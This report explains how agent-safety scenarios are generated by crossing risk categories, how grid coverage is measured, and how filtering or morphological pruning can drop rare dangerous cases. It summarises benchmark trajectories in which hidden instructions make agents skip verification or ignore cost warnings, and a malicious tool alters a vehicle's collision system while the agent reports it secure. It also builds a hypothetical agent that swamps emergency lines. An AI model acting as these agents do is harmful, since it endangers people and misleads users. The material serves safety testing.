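# Too many combinations and impossible ones when risk categories are crossed to generate agent safety scenarios

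## How crossing risk categories produces thousands of cells, some of them senseless

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions such as running code, calling other programs over the internet, sending messages or spending money. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its Claude models, uses a similar working definition. People can ignore a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent may already have deleted the files. Developers therefore test agents in dangerous situations before release. They also use examples of such situations to train agents and guard models, which are separate AI models that check what an agent does.

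An example is usually a trajectory, the full record of an agent's run, including the user's messages, the agent's tool calls, their results and the agent's replies. *AgentDoG* (2026), a paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory about a guard model of that name, treats a trajectory as a sequence of steps, each pairing an action with an observation. The whole trajectory counts as unsafe if at least one step is unsafe. The final reply can read as harmless after a tool call has done the damage, so checking only that reply is not enough. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 1,000 trajectories, gives the example of an agent that skips a verification step because of a hidden instruction and posts an unverified summary to the chat service Discord.

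Developers could collect real trajectories of this kind, but Li and colleagues note that these can be expensive, sensitive or unsafe to gather at scale. Ordinary use is also mostly low-risk. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, Anthropic found that nearly half were for software engineering and only 0.8 percent, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. A Claude model made these classifications, and some of the calls may have been simulations. Developers therefore have language models write the trajectories, and they need a way to get more than a few typical cases.

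A list of risks can guide which scenarios are generated. *AgentDoG* criticizes single flat lists for mixing different kinds of things. For example, prompt injection (instructions hidden in text the agent reads) is a source of risk, while unauthorized access is a consequence. The paper proposes three lists instead, for the source of the risk, the way the agent fails and the harm in the world. A scenario combines one entry from each list. The lists are harder to keep separate than they look, since *AgentDoG* itself puts unauthorized access under harm in its introduction and under agent behavior in the next section.

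### Axes, values and cells

Each of these lists is an axis, one property by which developers classify scenarios. A value is one category on an axis, and a cell is a combination that takes a single value from every axis. If there are k axes with v1, v2, ..., vk values, the number of cells is

N = v1 × v2 × ... × vk

Software testers count the configurations of a program in the same way. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with three operating systems, three browsers, two kinds of network and two databases, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations. One rule forbids using Linux, Internet Explorer and a local network together. It applies with either database, so it removes two combinations and leaves 34.

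The five-axis grid below applies the same multiplication to agent safety.

| Axis | Values | Examples | Cells so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk source | 8 | direct prompt injection, malicious tool execution | 8 |
| Failure mode | 14 | flawed planning, wasteful execution | 112 |
| Harm | 10 | privacy, financial, physical | 1,120 |
| Severity | 4 | minor, moderate, severe, catastrophic | 4,480 |
| Reversibility | 3 | at once, at a cost, never | 13,440 |

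The axes for source, failure and harm come from *AgentDoG*. Severity and reversibility are added here for illustration, but they have a precedent in *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), which treats the intensity, scale and reversibility of a harm as three of six separate properties that affect risk. *AURA-Eval* rewrites existing trajectories so that only one property changes. When Shang and colleagues removed the chance to review an action before it took effect, 52.3 percent of the cases that models had handled safely turned unsafe. Varying one property at a time limits the test set to 1,249 items from 157 starting trajectories. But no item makes, for example, both scale and reversibility worse, and the paper leaves such combinations to future work.

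Crossing the axes produces 13,440 cells, one for each combination. A single trajectory would tie a cell to one user, one set of tools and one wording, so each cell needs several. Ten per cell makes 134,400 trajectories. Language models can write that many (the training set in *AgentDoG* exceeds 100,000), but people can hardly check them all by hand. The full human audit by Li and colleagues covered 1,000.

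Fairly small editorial decisions change the total. *AgentDoG* splits improper tool use into four failure modes: using wrong parameters, choosing a malicious tool, using a sound tool in the wrong context, and failing to check a tool's output. Without that split, the failure axis would have 11 values and the grid would have 10,560 cells, 2,880 fewer than it has now.

Such grids exist outside office software too. *AgentDrive* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026) crosses seven axes to produce scenarios for AI models that drive vehicles: scenario type, driver behavior, environment, road layout, objective, difficulty and traffic density. Difficulty and density have three values each. If the other five axes had ten each, the product would be 900,000 cells, three times the 300,000 scenarios in the dataset. *AgentDrive* also sets physical limits that an ordinary program can check: accelerations must stay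 within 6 meters per second squared, and speeds must never fall below zero. But a program can't use a formula like that to check whether a wrong tool parameter could cause psychological harm, so a person or a model has to judge what the words mean.

### Four kinds of troublesome cell

That judgement matters most to developers who prune, meaning they delete cells they consider incoherent before anyone writes a scenario. A cell can look wrong for several reasons, and only some justify deleting it.

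Some cells contradict themselves by definition. *AgentDoG* defines malicious tool execution, one of the risk sources, as harm that a tool does when the agent runs it. Five of the fourteen failure modes concern only the agent's text and occur "without invoking tools or executing external actions". A cell that combines this risk source with one of these failure modes therefore requires the tool to both run and not run. Harm, severity and reversibility can still vary, so the contradiction affects 5 × 10 × 4 × 3 = 600 cells. If the definition only requires the failure itself to be free of tool use, however, such a cell could be coherent, because an agent could run a tool that secretly copies another customer's records into its results, then repeat those records in its answer.

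The two added axes can clash in the same way. If "catastrophe" means damage that nobody can quickly repair, then no catastrophe can have the value "at once" for reversibility, which rules out another 1,120 cells.

Other cells are coherent in general but impossible in a particular environment. An agent whose only tool is an office calendar operates no machinery and gives no medical guidance, so the 1,344 cells with physical harm don't apply to it. They can still apply to other agents, and even to this one if its calendar holds dialysis appointments, since cancelling one can endanger a life. *MirrorGuard* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer, reports a similar dependence on the environment in its generated tasks, where hate speech and harassment occur mostly in social and communication applications. To avoid impossible combinations, Shang and colleagues check before each rewrite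 whether the property they want to change suits the scenario.

Other cells are coherent and possible but rare. Irreversible actions, for example, made up fewer than one in a hundred of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled. Rare cells are a concern when the harm is also grave, which is not true of the company's own example of an irreversible action, an email to a customer. But the same sample contained a cluster of calls for moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around laboratories. An agent that supplied one wrong parameter in such a call could start a fire and permanently injure someone, yet a developer who sampled scenarios in proportion to real traffic would almost never draw that case.

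The hardest cells to judge are those that seem absurd only at first. One such cell crosses wasteful execution with irreversible physical harm. In *AgentDoG*, wasteful execution means that the agent completes a task correctly but uses far too much time, computing or money. Wasted computing time does not kill people, but an agent can cause deaths by wasting something other people depend on. For example, a building's agent might have to report fire alarms to the emergency services and confirm that the report arrived. It calls, fails to recognize the confirmation, and calls again hundreds of times on many lines. The report is accurate and gets through, but the repeated calls occupy every call-taker, and people with heart attacks elsewhere in the city wait too long and die.

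Although the agent is invented, similar bottlenecks have occurred. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Ellison urges Google to resolve issue* (2023), described how accidental calls from phones tie up 911 lines and divert responders from real emergencies. In England, Devon and Cornwall Police linked record volumes of 999 calls partly to an Android update that made phones call for help after five presses of the power button. Even silent calls take up staff time, because officers have to ring back. AI systems already do work related to emergency calls. New Orleans uses AI to screen some duplicate calls about car crashes when no human call-taker is free, according to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026). One cluster of tool calls in the sample from Anthropic consisted of responses to fire emergencies.

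This combination is a good test of any method for handling the grid. Its coordinates are an internal failure of the agent as the risk source (there is no attacker), wasteful execution, physical harm, catastrophic severity and "never" for reversibility. A plausible pruning rule, "waste causes no physical harm", would delete it together with 95 others. A hasty classifier could also misfile it under *AgentDoG*'s separate harm category for the depletion of public services, including emergency services, which the scenario also fits. Li and colleagues tell annotators to label the principal consequence, which here is the deaths.

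### Measuring how much of the grid a dataset covers

Few datasets fill such a grid, so developers need to measure how much of it they have reached. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) gives a general formula for the coverage of a dataset D:

coverage = (combinations of values from t axes that appear in D) ÷ (all valid combinations of values from t axes)

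This is called t-way coverage. It counts single values when t = 1 (marginal coverage), pairs when t = 2 (pairwise coverage), and whole cells when t equals the number of axes (full-cell coverage).

A toy table with three axes of two values each shows how much these figures can differ. Ticks mark the cells for which a dataset has a trajectory.

| Risk source | Harm | Reversibility | Dataset A | Dataset B |
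|---|---|---|---|---|
| user | financial | reversible | | ✓ |
| user | financial | irreversible | | |
| user | physical | reversible | | |
| user | physical | irreversible | ✓ | ✓ |
| tool | financial | reversible | ✓ | |
| tool | financial | irreversible | | ✓ |
| tool | physical | reversible | | ✓ |
| tool | physical | irreversible | | |

There are six single values, twelve pairs and eight cells. Dataset A's two trajectories contain all six values, so its marginal coverage is complete, but they cover only six of the twelve pairs and two of the eight cells. Dataset B is a small covering array, which is a list of cells that contains every combination of values from any t axes (here, t = 2). Its four trajectories cover all twelve pairs but only four of the eight cells. Neither dataset has a trajectory in which a tool does irreversible physical harm.

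The gap between covering every value and covering every combination widens as the grid grows. The five-axis grid has 39 values, and 14 well-chosen trajectories can show each at least once. Those 14 contain at most 140 of the 568 pairs and about 0.1 percent of the cells. Published datasets have the same gap. An early release of ATBench, described in *AgentDoG*, covers all 8 sources, 14 failure modes and 10 harms with 250 unsafe trajectories. Each has one label per axis, so they can fill at most 250 of the 1,120 cells, or 22 percent. The 497 unsafe trajectories in the larger release by Li and colleagues can fill at most 44 percent.

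Balancing each axis separately does not ensure that their combinations are covered. Ferrag and colleagues try to achieve coverage by maximizing the summed entropy of their seven axes. Entropy measures how evenly scenarios are spread over an axis's values, and is highest when all values are equally frequent. Suppose a third of the scenarios were hard with dense traffic, a third medium with medium traffic, and a third easy with light traffic. Both axes would have maximum entropy, but six of the nine pairs would be empty. Ferrag and colleagues name aggressive driving in dense traffic and bad weather as a compound danger that the grid can produce, but their formula does not reward including that combination. In the finished dataset, difficulty splits into rough thirds, but most scenarios take place by day in clear weather.

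In ordinary software, test sets with higher coverage tend to find more faults. Qin and colleagues compared 295,624 test sets on open-source programs and found that t-way coverage was a valid predictor of fault detection. It is less certain how well this applies to agents, because an agent may behave safely in a cell on one run and unsafely on the next.

Pruning can also raise a coverage score without any new trajectories, because the formula counts only valid combinations in its denominator. Removing the bottom row of the toy table as senseless raises dataset B's full-cell coverage from four of eight cells to four of seven, while its pairwise coverage stays complete. Developers who wrongly deleted the test cell from the five-axis grid would also see their full-cell score rise slightly if they had no trajectory for it.

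## How AgentDoG and ATBench draw each axis at random and filter afterwards

Researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory made the training data in *AgentDoG* and the ATBench benchmark without first removing any combinations of categories. They draw a combination at random, have language models write a trajectory for it, and discard the trajectory if it fails a check. A combination that makes no sense therefore wastes some attempts. If the draw is uniform, a rare dangerous combination gets as many attempts as any other, but its trajectories still have to pass the checks.

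### From a random draw to a finished trajectory

For each trajectory, the pipeline independently draws one of 8 risk sources, one of 14 failure modes and one of 10 harms, which gives 1,120 possible combinations. The total would be higher if the pipeline also drew severity or reversibility. The risk sources cover the user's input, the environment, the tools and the agent's own reasoning, and the harms range from lost privacy to unfair treatment.

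The pipeline also sets in advance whether the agent will handle the danger well or badly, and it draws some candidate tools from a library of about 10,000. It draws the tools separately from the risk, so the two can be a poor match. For example, it might pair physical harm with tools that only look up a blogger's followers.

A component called the planner then has to invent a task that fits the drawn combination. It first reasons in free text about a plausible multi-step task and where the danger could enter. Then it writes a structured plan with the task, the tools, the order of the steps and the exact point at which the danger appears. *AgentDoG* describes no way for the planner to reject an unworkable draw, so a contradictory cell goes forward like any other. On a strict reading of the definitions, a malicious tool cannot combine with a text-only failure. That makes 50 of the 1,120 cells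 contradictory, and about 4.5 percent of uniform draws would land on them.

Other components carry out the plan. One writes the user's request, another writes the agent's replies and tool calls, and a third makes up the tools' results. If the danger comes from a tool, the made-up result contains the malicious or false content at the planned point. In a trajectory meant to be unsafe, the agent fails to notice the danger and continues.

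For ATBench, Li and colleagues extended this procedure by writing safe and unsafe versions of the same scenario, inventing extra tools where the public collections had gaps, and delaying some dangers so that an early step causes harm only much later. One of their trajectories combines malicious tool execution, insecure interaction and physical harm. The agent runs a vehicle diagnostic tool that should only read data, but the tool also changes the sensitivity of the collision-avoidance system, and the agent reports that the vehicle appears secure. A developer listing typical agent failures from memory could easily have missed this combination, which is a good argument for drawing cells at random.

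### What the checks reject

Ordinary code first checks each trajectory for structural faults. The turns must be complete and in order, the tools must exist in the library, and the arguments must be parseable. The pipeline also discards trajectories that skip or repeat steps or are much too short or too long.

Rules and language models then check the content against the drawn labels. If the drawn label is a corrupted tool result, the danger must appear in a tool result, not in the user's message. The agent's failure and the resulting harm must match their labels too. For unsafe trajectories, the agent's actions after the danger appears must also show the harm or a clear path to it.

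About 52 percent of trajectories pass the filter. *AgentDoG* attributes the losses to incomplete conversations, tool arguments that a program cannot parse, content that does not match the labels, and poor coherence. It gives only one pass rate for all four, although they mean different things for coverage. A formatting error can happen in any cell, and the next attempt may succeed, whereas a label mismatch may mean that the planner could not write a scenario that fit the cell and wrote an easier one instead. Even if every attempt at the 50 contradictory cells failed, they would account for only 4.5 of the 48 percentage points lost.

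It is also unclear how many trajectories remained after filtering. The paper gives the size of the dataset as "over 100k" but doesn't specify whether this is the count before or after filtering. If it is the count before, about 52,000 trajectories remained. If it is the count after, the models wrote about 192,000 in total.

The advantage of filtering over pruning is that wrongly rejecting a coherent scenario loses only one trajectory, and later draws can still fill the cell, whereas a bad pruning rule removes the cell permanently. But a language model that rejects a certain kind of scenario as implausible will probably reject it every time. The cell then ends up just as empty as if it had been pruned, and there is no written rule to dispute.

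### How many cells random draws reach

Suppose every value on an axis is equally likely. One draw then hits a particular cell with probability 1/N, where N is the number of cells, and misses it with probability 1 − 1/N. Because the draws are independent, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)^n. The chance of at least one hit, which is also the share of the grid that a developer should expect to fill, is

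expected coverage = 1 − (1 − 1/N)^n

| Uniform draws | Expected share of the 1,120 cells |
|---|---|
| 250 | 20% |
| 497 | 36% |
| 2,600 | 90% |
| 5,200 | 99% |

On average, 497 uniform draws, one for each unsafe trajectory in ATBench, would fill about 36 percent of the grid, or some 400 cells. They would fill 44 percent if every draw landed in a different cell, but some cells would be drawn more than once. The same draws would cover about 98 percent of the 332 possible pairs of values.

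Filling the whole grid takes about 8,500 draws on average. When k of the N cells are still empty, a draw hits one of them with probability k/N, so filling the next cell takes N/k draws on average. These waits add up to N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N). The last 11 cells take around 3,400 draws, since nearly every draw by then lands on a full cell. For the five-axis grid, which has twelve times as many cells, the total is about 135,000.

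These figures are for uniform draws, and any unevenness lowers the expected coverage. Some combinations become much rarer because the probabilities multiply. If a risk source came up in 5 percent of draws, a failure mode in 2 percent and a harm in 4 percent, their combination would come up once in 25,000 draws, compared with once in 1,120 under uniform draws. *AgentDoG* reports that its developers controlled the coverage of categories and deliberately kept some infrequent combinations, so its draws may not have been exactly uniform. Frequencies differed enough that the laboratory rebalanced the data for a later version, *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026).

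The real share of filled cells in ATBench could be above or below the 36 percent estimate, with a ceiling of 44 percent. Filtering can empty cells, while deliberate balancing can fill more of them than chance would. *AgentDoG* charts how its data are distributed over the three axes, but neither it nor Li and colleagues state how many cells contain a trajectory. The benchmark's labels are public, so anyone could count the filled cells.

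*Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) later adapted the same engine to an agent that works across a user's tools and messages and to OpenAI's coding agent, and it has the same gap. It breaks results down by single values, such as one risk source or one harm, so a guard model could score well on every value without ever being tested on a particular combination.

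The draw also doesn't control how severe the harm is. Physical harm covers anything from a bruised hand to a hundred deaths. The building agent that swamps emergency call-takers with repeated fire reports belongs to the cell for internal failure, wasteful execution and physical harm. In 100,000 uniform draws, the pipeline would attempt that cell about 89 times, but the draw doesn't specify deaths, so a planner could use minor injuries every time. In the version for OpenClaw, Yang and colleagues include reversibility among the attributes that can describe an action, but they use it to describe and divide up trajectories, and the engine still draws only source, failure and harm.

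### How the checks can empty a cell

An overall pass rate of 52 percent does not mean that every cell passes at 52 percent. If a cell's own pass rate is r, the chance that at least one of its trajectories survives n uniform draws is

1 − (1 − r/N)^n

The table applies this to three invented cells. The right-hand column assumes 956 draws, which would leave about 497 trajectories at the overall pass rate.

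| Pass rate of the cell | Expected survivors from 100,000 draws | Chance of any survivor from 956 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 46 | 36% |
| 5% | 4 or 5 | 4% |
| 1% | about 1 | 1% |

These numbers are illustrative, because neither paper publishes pass rates by cell. A cell with a 5 percent pass rate would probably still appear in a large training set, with a tenth of the usual examples, but it would almost certainly be missing from a benchmark the size of ATBench. If half the draws were for safe trajectories, the numbers of unsafe trajectories that pass the filter, shown in the middle column, would halve.

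Pass rates will probably be low in some of the cells that matter most. The checks look for harm, or a path to it, within the trajectory, but the fire-alarm agent's tool results would show only that its calls went through, not that people died. The agent has also followed its instructions and completed its task, so a judge looking for an obvious deviation or a misused tool may find neither. A careful planner could make the danger visible by having a tool return a warning about blocked emergency lines, but the danger would then be easier to spot than it might be in real use.

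The judge probably also checks some risk sources more reliably than others. Li and colleagues asked models to name the risk source of unsafe trajectories. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right in 73.8 percent of cases where a user gave malicious instructions, but in almost none where the source was a malicious tool. Confirming a label is easier than naming one, so such a model would do better as a filter than these results suggest. Still, a judge that barely recognizes malicious tools may well reject good trajectories about them, or accept trajectories where the risk comes from another source.

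Developers could find the affected cells without writing anything new, because every rejected trajectory still has its drawn labels attached. They could count attempts and survivors for each cell and separate label mismatches from formatting errors. If a cell had a true pass rate of 5 percent, there would be only about a 1 percent chance that all 89 attempts failed. It would therefore be worth having a person review any cell with no survivors and decide whether the combination is incoherent or just hard for this planner and judge.

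### Which cell a trajectory belongs to

A count of filled cells is also accurate only if the labels are right. Five members of the ATBench team reviewed all 1,000 trajectories after they had passed the automatic checks. Two reviewers read each trajectory independently, and a third settled disagreements. They changed only 5 verdicts of safe or unsafe, but they corrected 165 category labels in 129 unsafe trajectories (64 risk sources, 67 failure modes and 34 harms). About 26 percent of the unsafe trajectories had therefore been in the wrong cell despite the automatic checks. *AgentDoG* describes no comparable audit of its much larger training set.

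Such errors could do the most damage in difficult cells. The engine chooses the labels before it writes the trajectory, so a wrong label can mean that the trajectory drifted from its assigned labels and the judge missed it. Suppose 80 of 89 attempts at a difficult cell drift into easier neighboring cells, and the judge misses one in ten of those. The cell would then contain eight mislabelled trajectories and at most nine correctly labelled ones, so it would look about twice as full as it is.

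People who know the definitions also disagree. Li and colleagues had three graduate students independently label 50 unsafe trajectories, then compared their answers with the audited labels.

| Axis | Average agreement | Range across the three annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Risk source | 84.7% | 82–86% |
| Failure mode | 67.3% | 60–72% |
| Harm | 84.7% | 80–88% |

If disagreements on the three axes are independent, an annotator chooses the same cell as the benchmark in 0.847 × 0.673 × 0.847 = 48 percent of cases. If they are not independent, the same averages allow anything from 37 to 67 percent. The audit corrected 26 percent of the unsafe trajectories, whereas independent corrections would have touched about 30 percent. Errors therefore seem to cluster slightly, which suggests a figure slightly above 48 percent.

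Choosing a harm category can be hard. In one of the benchmark's examples, instructions planted in a user's request tell the agent to verify the email addresses of 500 contacts and ignore warnings about cost. The agent sees in the accounts that each check incurs a fee, and continues. The benchmark labels the harm as functional, a category for wasted resources and poor performance that no other category captures. But the fees are a monetary loss, so financial harm seems at least as good a label, and it would put the trajectory in a different cell.

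One trajectory with the right labels is weak evidence that a dataset covers a rare dangerous cell, because there is roughly an even chance that another annotator would put it in a different cell. With five such trajectories, the chance that an annotator confirms at least one rises to 96 percent, if the judgments are independent. Five per cell would mean 5,600 unsafe trajectories for this grid, more than eleven times as many as ATBench has. Merging the four kinds of improper tool use might raise agreement and shrink the grid, but developers could then no longer tell a wrong parameter from a malicious tool.

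The language models in these tests cannot yet take over this work. GPT-5.4 matched the ATBench labels 33.6 percent of the time for risk source, 13.5 percent for failure mode and 30.2 percent for harm. If its errors on the three axes are independent, it matches all three labels in about one of every 70 trajectories.

That makes the labelling of the earlier 500-trajectory release a little puzzling. Four language models voted on each label, and people broke the ties. *AgentDoG* also tests three of the four on the finished benchmark, where they matched the final failure mode in 20.4, 17.6 and 14.4 percent of cases. If they had voted as they answered in the test, at most 52 percent of the final labels could have received two votes, even if the fourth model was always right. When voting, the models did see the tool definitions, which may have helped them, or people may have decided many of the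 labels.

### Realism and training value

Some of the trajectories that pass the checks are good. Three graduate students rated sampled ATBench trajectories for realism on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.09. The users' requests scored lowest, averaging 4.02. Li and colleagues suggest that the generated users put all their background and conditions into one message, while real people would write less or spread it over several turns. They also warn against treating the benchmark as a picture of how deployed agents behave. The ratings cover only trajectories that had already passed a plausibility check, and each student rated 50, so they are almost no help in judging quality in any particular cell.

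The generated data also help train models. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 2,000 generated trajectories and tested it on *R-Judge* (2024), a set of agent records labelled safe or unsafe by trained annotators. Its accuracy rose from 81.0 to 87.6 percent, or about 38 more correct answers across the 571 records that *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) counts in that set. The test records did not come from the generation engine, so the model must have learned something beyond patterns specific to that engine.

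It is much harder to credit the gain to coverage. In *R-Judge*, a model only has to judge each record safe or unsafe, and the 301 risky records could occupy at most 27 percent of the 1,120 cells even if someone labelled them on all three axes. A model could judge 38 more records correctly just by getting better at common dangers. To test coverage, researchers would have to train two models on equally large sets, one spread over many cells and one concentrated in a few, and compare them on cells that the narrow set lacks. On the ATBench labels, training raised the small model's accuracy from 6.6 to 32.2 percent for risk source, from 3.0 to 12.3 percent for failure mode and from 8.2 to 31.5 percent for harm. If the errors are independent, though, the trained model still gets all three labels right in only about one trajectory in 80.

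## How morphological analysis and the PiSAs generator delete impossible combinations first

Deleting incoherent cells from the grid first avoids wasting random draws on them. Planners have done this for decades using general morphological analysis, a method that goes back to Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss-American astronomer who applied it to problems ranging from astronomy to politics. A few hundred judgements can cut thousands of cells to a manageable number. But a single mistaken judgement can also delete coherent cells, usually many at once.

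### Judging pairs of values

*Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) explains a computer-aided version that Ritchey has used in more than 100 projects. A group of experts judges whether each pair of values from two different axes can occur together and records the answers in a consistency matrix, a table that sets each value against every value on the other axes. If two values cannot occur together, every cell that contains the pair is deleted.

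This saves work because the number of pairs grows much more slowly than the number of cells. For axes with v1, v2, ..., vk values, the number of pairs is

P = v1 × v2 + v1 × v3 + ... + v(k−1) × vk

Nine axes with four values each make 262,144 cells but only 576 pairs of values from different axes. The five-axis grid has 13,440 cells and 568 such pairs. At one minute per judgement, checking every pair in the five-axis grid would take about nine and a half hours, while checking every cell would take 224 hours.

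Experts can often skip part of the matrix. Ritchey has them ask first whether two axes constrain each other directly. He warns that people tend to see direct links where only indirect ones exist, and then rule out combinations that are possible. In the five-axis grid, the pairing of failure mode and harm is a good candidate for skipping. How an agent fails does not determine who gets hurt, because that also depends on what its tools are connected to. Skipping this pair would save 140 judgements.

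Ritchey distinguishes three reasons for ruling out a pair.

| Reason | Ritchey's example | An example for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | giving everyone in Sweden the same quality of bomb shelter, but favoring only the largest cities | a catastrophe, defined as damage beyond quick repair, that someone reverses at once |
| Empirical | preventing an earthquake | physical harm from an agent that can only edit a calendar |
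| Normative | giving a rescue service specialized equipment without proper training | an agent that changes patients' doses without a doctor's approval |

Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, warns against mixing normative reasons for exclusion with the other two kinds, because a moral objection can be mistaken for evidence, or a weak factual claim can hide a moral concern. He asks analysts to use normative exclusions with care and to label them. This matters especially in safety testing, because developers want scenarios in which agents do what they should not. The view that no hospital should allow a practice is therefore not a reason to delete the cell that describes it.

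Deleting pairs for empirical reasons is probably a bigger threat to rare dangerous cells. Ritchey counts a pair as empirically inconsistent if it is impossible or highly improbable. That threshold treats rare events like impossible ones, though it may suit a planner who wants a short list of futures. Even the calendar example in the table is wrong if the calendar contains dialysis appointments.

Ritchey's matrix has a middle mark for pairs that are possible but unlikely or debatable, and cells containing such pairs can stay. Zwicky, who worked by hand, used only two marks, possible and impossible. Ritchey also tells analysts to keep an open mind about combinations that seem impossible at first or "just plain weird".

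### How 768 Norwegian scenarios became twelve

*Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*, a study for Norway's armed forces, shows the whole procedure. Johansen set out to cover every external threat to the country's security, using a grid with four axes: 4 kinds of actor, 4 goals, 8 methods and 6 means. This gives 4 × 4 × 8 × 6 = 768 cells and 176 pairs of values. After a small group of experts judged the pairs, only 12 cells were left, a reduction of more than 98 percent. Johansen then grouped these into six classes, from criminality to strategic attack.

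Surprisingly, Johansen ruled out the pair "state" and "military control over entire territory". Johansen grants that the pair is valid in general, but found only one state that might try to conquer Norway, Russia, and judged that Russia could not build up enough forces before Norway and NATO had a defense in place. Only 24 cells contain this pair, but Johansen also assumed that replacing Norway's government would require control of the whole country. Ruling out the pair therefore also removed all 192 cells with regime change as the goal.

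Reversing the judgement would probably restore only one scenario, in which a state occupies all of Norway with large forces to replace its government, but it would be the gravest in the set. Leaving it out may not matter much for planning an army, because the twelve still include a large attack on part of the country, and forces prepared for that would be useful in a full invasion. Leaving it out is riskier in a safety test, because an agent that behaves well in one dangerous situation can still fail in a worse one.

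The deletion is also hard to reconcile with Johansen's argument for the method. He criticizes conventional scenario planning for failing on futures that are very unlikely but potentially disastrous, and argues that a scenario belongs in the set if it might happen, whatever its probability. Yet his test of empirical consistency excludes anything that rests on "highly improbable assumptions", so applying it strictly removes the unlikely futures he wants to keep.

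Counting how often each value appears in the twelve remaining cells would have drawn attention to the problem. Two of the 22 values on the four axes, regime change and control of the entire territory, appear in none of them. Ritchey's software guards against a similar problem by requiring each value to be compatible with at least one value on every other axis. If a value has no match on an axis, the experts must add an option such as "none of the above". Johansen recommends a sensitivity analysis, which means changing individual judgements to see how the result changes.

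Empirical judgements also go out of date. When the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) later reviewed the 2006 scenario set, it added classes for influence operations and for economic pressure and positioning. An agent's circumstances can change much faster than a country's. If a developer connects the calendar agent to a hospital's booking system, a pruning rule that was correct may become wrong the same day.

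### What a few bans do to the five-axis grid

Banning six pairs of values removes the contradictions in the five-axis grid that follow from strict definitions. Five of the pairs combine malicious tool execution with a failure mode that involves no tools, and the sixth combines catastrophe with immediate reversal. The bans delete 1,670 cells, or 12 percent of the grid. Ritchey reports that a typical analysis removes 90 or even 99 percent. To approach that here, developers would have to ban many pairs that are unlikely but possible.

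Banning one pair can delete a lot or a little, depending on the length of the other axes.

| Banned pair | Cells deleted |
|---|---|
| wasteful execution + physical harm | 96 |
| wasteful execution + catastrophic severity | 240 |
| wasteful execution + "never" reversible | 320 |
| catastrophic severity + reversible "at once" | 1,120 |

The first ban removes 96 combinations (8 risk sources × 4 severities × 3 degrees of reversibility). One of them covers an agent whose repeated fire reports block emergency lines, causing deaths. The definitions don't support the ban, because *AgentDoG* lists time, computing and money only as examples of what an agent can waste, so phone lines could also count.

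The second and third bans would delete the same cell. If a panel had an independent one-in-three chance of making each of these three mistakes, the cell would survive (2/3)³ ≈ 30 percent of the time. A cell that looks odd in several ways is therefore easy to delete by mistake, even if no single mistake is likely.

Small error rates add up in the same way across the grid. Every cell in it contains ten pairs, and a single ban is enough to delete the cell. If experts wrongly ban a share e of the coherent pairs, and their mistakes are independent, the share of coherent cells they should expect to lose is

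wrongly deleted share = 1 − (1 − e)^10

With an error rate of 1 percent, they lose about 10 percent of the coherent cells. At 5 percent, they lose about 40 percent.

Judging values in pairs also misses contradictions that appear only when three values are combined. Suppose developers define minor physical harm as an injury that heals completely. Each pair of values is still possible, because a bruise is physical and minor, a death is physical and irreversible, and the harm from sending a mildly embarrassing email can be minor and irreversible. But a harm that is physical, minor and irreversible contradicts the definition.

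The contradiction affects 8 × 14 = 112 cells, and banning any pair of values would delete other cells too. Banning physical harm with "never" would delete 448 cells, of which 336 don't have the contradiction, including the one with the blocked emergency lines. Banning minor harm with "never" would delete 1,120. Developers need a rule that names all three values, like the one about Linux in Qin and colleagues' example. But the five-axis grid has 3,828 combinations of three values, so judging them all would take nearly seven times as long as judging the pairs.

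### How PiSAs checks what is left

Software can allow rules of any length and check some of their consequences. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) does this in the generator for a benchmark that tests whether AI agents shared by several colleagues leak private information. The benchmark has 265 scenarios from nine kinds of workplace decision, such as whether a drone flight may go ahead or where a hospital patient should go next.

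For each kind of decision, an author lists the relevant facts, the possible values of each fact and the rules for deciding. The author can also mark combinations as invalid because they are contradictory or operationally impossible. A program then generates every combination of values, deletes the invalid ones and applies the rules to find the correct decision for each of the rest.

Next the program checks that at least one remaining cell leads to each intended decision and that every fact affects the decision in some cell. Authors can also list cases that must appear, and the program checks that these lead to the intended decision.

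The hospital task, simplified here from six facts to three, shows how this works. Gupta and colleagues give the rules for patients who are unstable and for those who need help walking but have support at home. The other two rules are this report's own.

| Clinically stable? | Walks unaided? | Support at home? | Decision | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | either | either | stay in hospital | 4 |
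| yes | yes | either | go home without services | 2 |
| yes | no | yes | go home with health services | 1 |
| yes | no | no | go to inpatient rehabilitation | 1 |

If an author wrongly declared that people who need help walking never have support at home, no remaining cell would lead to home health services, and the program would report the problem. The same check would have flagged the missing regime change in Norway, if the planners had listed it as an outcome that must stay reachable.

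The program would not catch every mistake. Suppose the author makes the plausible mistake of declaring that an unstable patient cannot walk unaided, when someone with a dangerous heart rhythm may be able to. The rule deletes two of the eight cells, but the program reports no error because all four decisions are still reachable and all three facts still matter.

The mistake can also make the benchmark's answers wrong for the cells that remain. For each cell, the generator finds the smallest set of facts that settles the decision and leaves the other decision facts out of the scenario. Before the deletion, a patient had to be stable and walk unaided to be sent home without services. After it, every remaining patient who walks unaided is also stable, so walking unaided is enough to settle the decision. The generator would then drop the doctor's report on stability, and the benchmark would count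 an agent as correct for discharging patients without it.

The reachability check would also miss the deletion of the emergency-line cell from the five-axis grid. After a ban on combining wasteful execution with physical harm, all 39 values still appear in the remaining 13,344 cells. To catch the deletion, a developer would have to think of that cell beforehand and put it on a list of cases that must appear.

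### How well language models spot such mistakes

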